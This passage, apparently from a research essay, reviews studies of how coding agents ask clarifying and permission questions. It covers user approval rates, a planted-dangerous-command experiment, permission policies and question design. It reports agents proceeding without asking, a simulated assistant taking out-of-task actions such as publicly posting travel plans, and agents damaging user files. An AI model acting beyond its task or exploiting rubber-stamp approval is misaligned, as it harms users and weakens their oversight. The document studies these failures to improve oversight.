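The best evidence comes from coding agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses sessions with the company's agent, Claude Code. The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. It stopped to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to clarify a vague request in 13%, and to seek approval in 11%. Anthropic cautions that the agent may not have stopped at the right moments.

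*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) gives a less favourable picture, based on almost 18,000 sessions by open-source developers, about 69% of them with Claude Code. Agents rarely stopped to ask for clarification. Users interrupted in 4.5% of turns and corrected, rejected or reported a failure in another 45.7%. Some of those corrections may have been unavoidable, but they suggest that agents often went ahead when a question would have helped. The two findings are compatible, because agents can ask more often on hard tasks and still ask rarely.

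Agents also ask for permission before certain actions, such as running a command. These requests usually depend on the kind of action, not on whether the agent is unsure what the person wants. They are far more common than clarifying questions, so they provide most of the evidence on how people respond to frequent requests.

### When approval becomes automatic

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission requests. This doesn't prove that users are careless, since most commands are safe. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

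The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also published the figures to support replacing most requests with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The programmer Simon Willison agreed that constant confirmation requests don't keep people safe, but pointed out that the check let 11% through.

If people respond to an agent's questions this way, an approval is weak evidence about what they want. Suppose they approve 99% of safe actions and, as in the experiment, 86.4% of dangerous ones. If an action was 90% likely to be safe, an approval raises that probability to only 91%, while a rejection raises the probability that it is dangerous from 10% to about 60%. An agent that deletes candidates after every approval will often delete the one that correctly identified the action as dangerous.

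Asking less often may not be enough to make people more careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as posting publicly that the user was travelling, went beyond the assigned task.

| When the assistant asked | Requests per person | Out-of-task actions approved when asked |
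|---|---|---|
| Before every action | 18.0 | 40% |
| When a model flagged the action | 10.0 | 46% |
| According to rules the person had set | 10.9 | 67% |

The people who got the most requests approved the smallest share of the out-of-task actions. Those who set their own rules could have banned whole types of action, but they chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules and then approved most of the actions they were asked about. Some of the actions may have seemed helpful, since at least 84% of people in every group approved a call to the airport. The day was too short to show what happens after 50 requests.

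Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and 47.7% of those who answered the questions on permission said they read requests carefully. About 21% said they approved by default, and a third said they had become less careful over time. However, 77% said they paid more attention to requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, so people may still read a rare request carefully if its consequences are obvious.

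People can also supervise without answering requests. Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in over 40%. Experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Interrupting can work well when mistakes are reversible, but it can't replace an answer that the agent needs before it does something irreversible, such as shredding the papers.

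### What a good question contains

A question should offer a short list of actions, each of which is best under at least one remaining candidate objective. *CONTRA* (2026) applies a similar test to coding by looking for questions whose answers would change what the program does. In a comparison of four methods with a limit of five questions, CONTRA had the best balance between finding necessary questions and avoiding unnecessary ones. ClarifyGPT, which asks when sampled programs behave differently, asked many unnecessary questions. Sampled programs can differ because one contains an error, which the user can't resolve by stating a preference.

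The question should also state how the consequences of the options differ. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that uninformative requests for approval contributed to 31 of them. The requests showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. Approving "python3 setup.py", for example, permits whatever the script contains. In the office example, "May I run the shredder?" is just as unhelpful. A better question is "Should I shred these papers or file them? I can't recover them after shredding." Salerno and colleagues likewise recommend making clear whether the user can undo an action.

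People may find it easier to judge a whole plan than a single command. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it presented, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Plans may contain more to object to, but a plan also shows the person where a series of harmless-looking steps leads.

Finally, the person needs a way to reject every option and explain why. Salerno and colleagues advise distinguishing between rejecting one action and rejecting an approach. "Not that bowl" rules out far fewer objectives than "don't use the microwave", and an agent that confuses the two will delete the wrong candidates. If the person rejects every option, the agent should let them say what they want instead, as KnowNo does.

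Without that choice, the list can influence the person's answer. In *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026), a coding agent trying to speed up programs asked its user 35 structured questions, 24 of which included an option to accept the current result or stop. The user often replied with questions instead. At the turning points the researchers could trace, those questions led the agent to take measurements it could have taken earlier and to change course.
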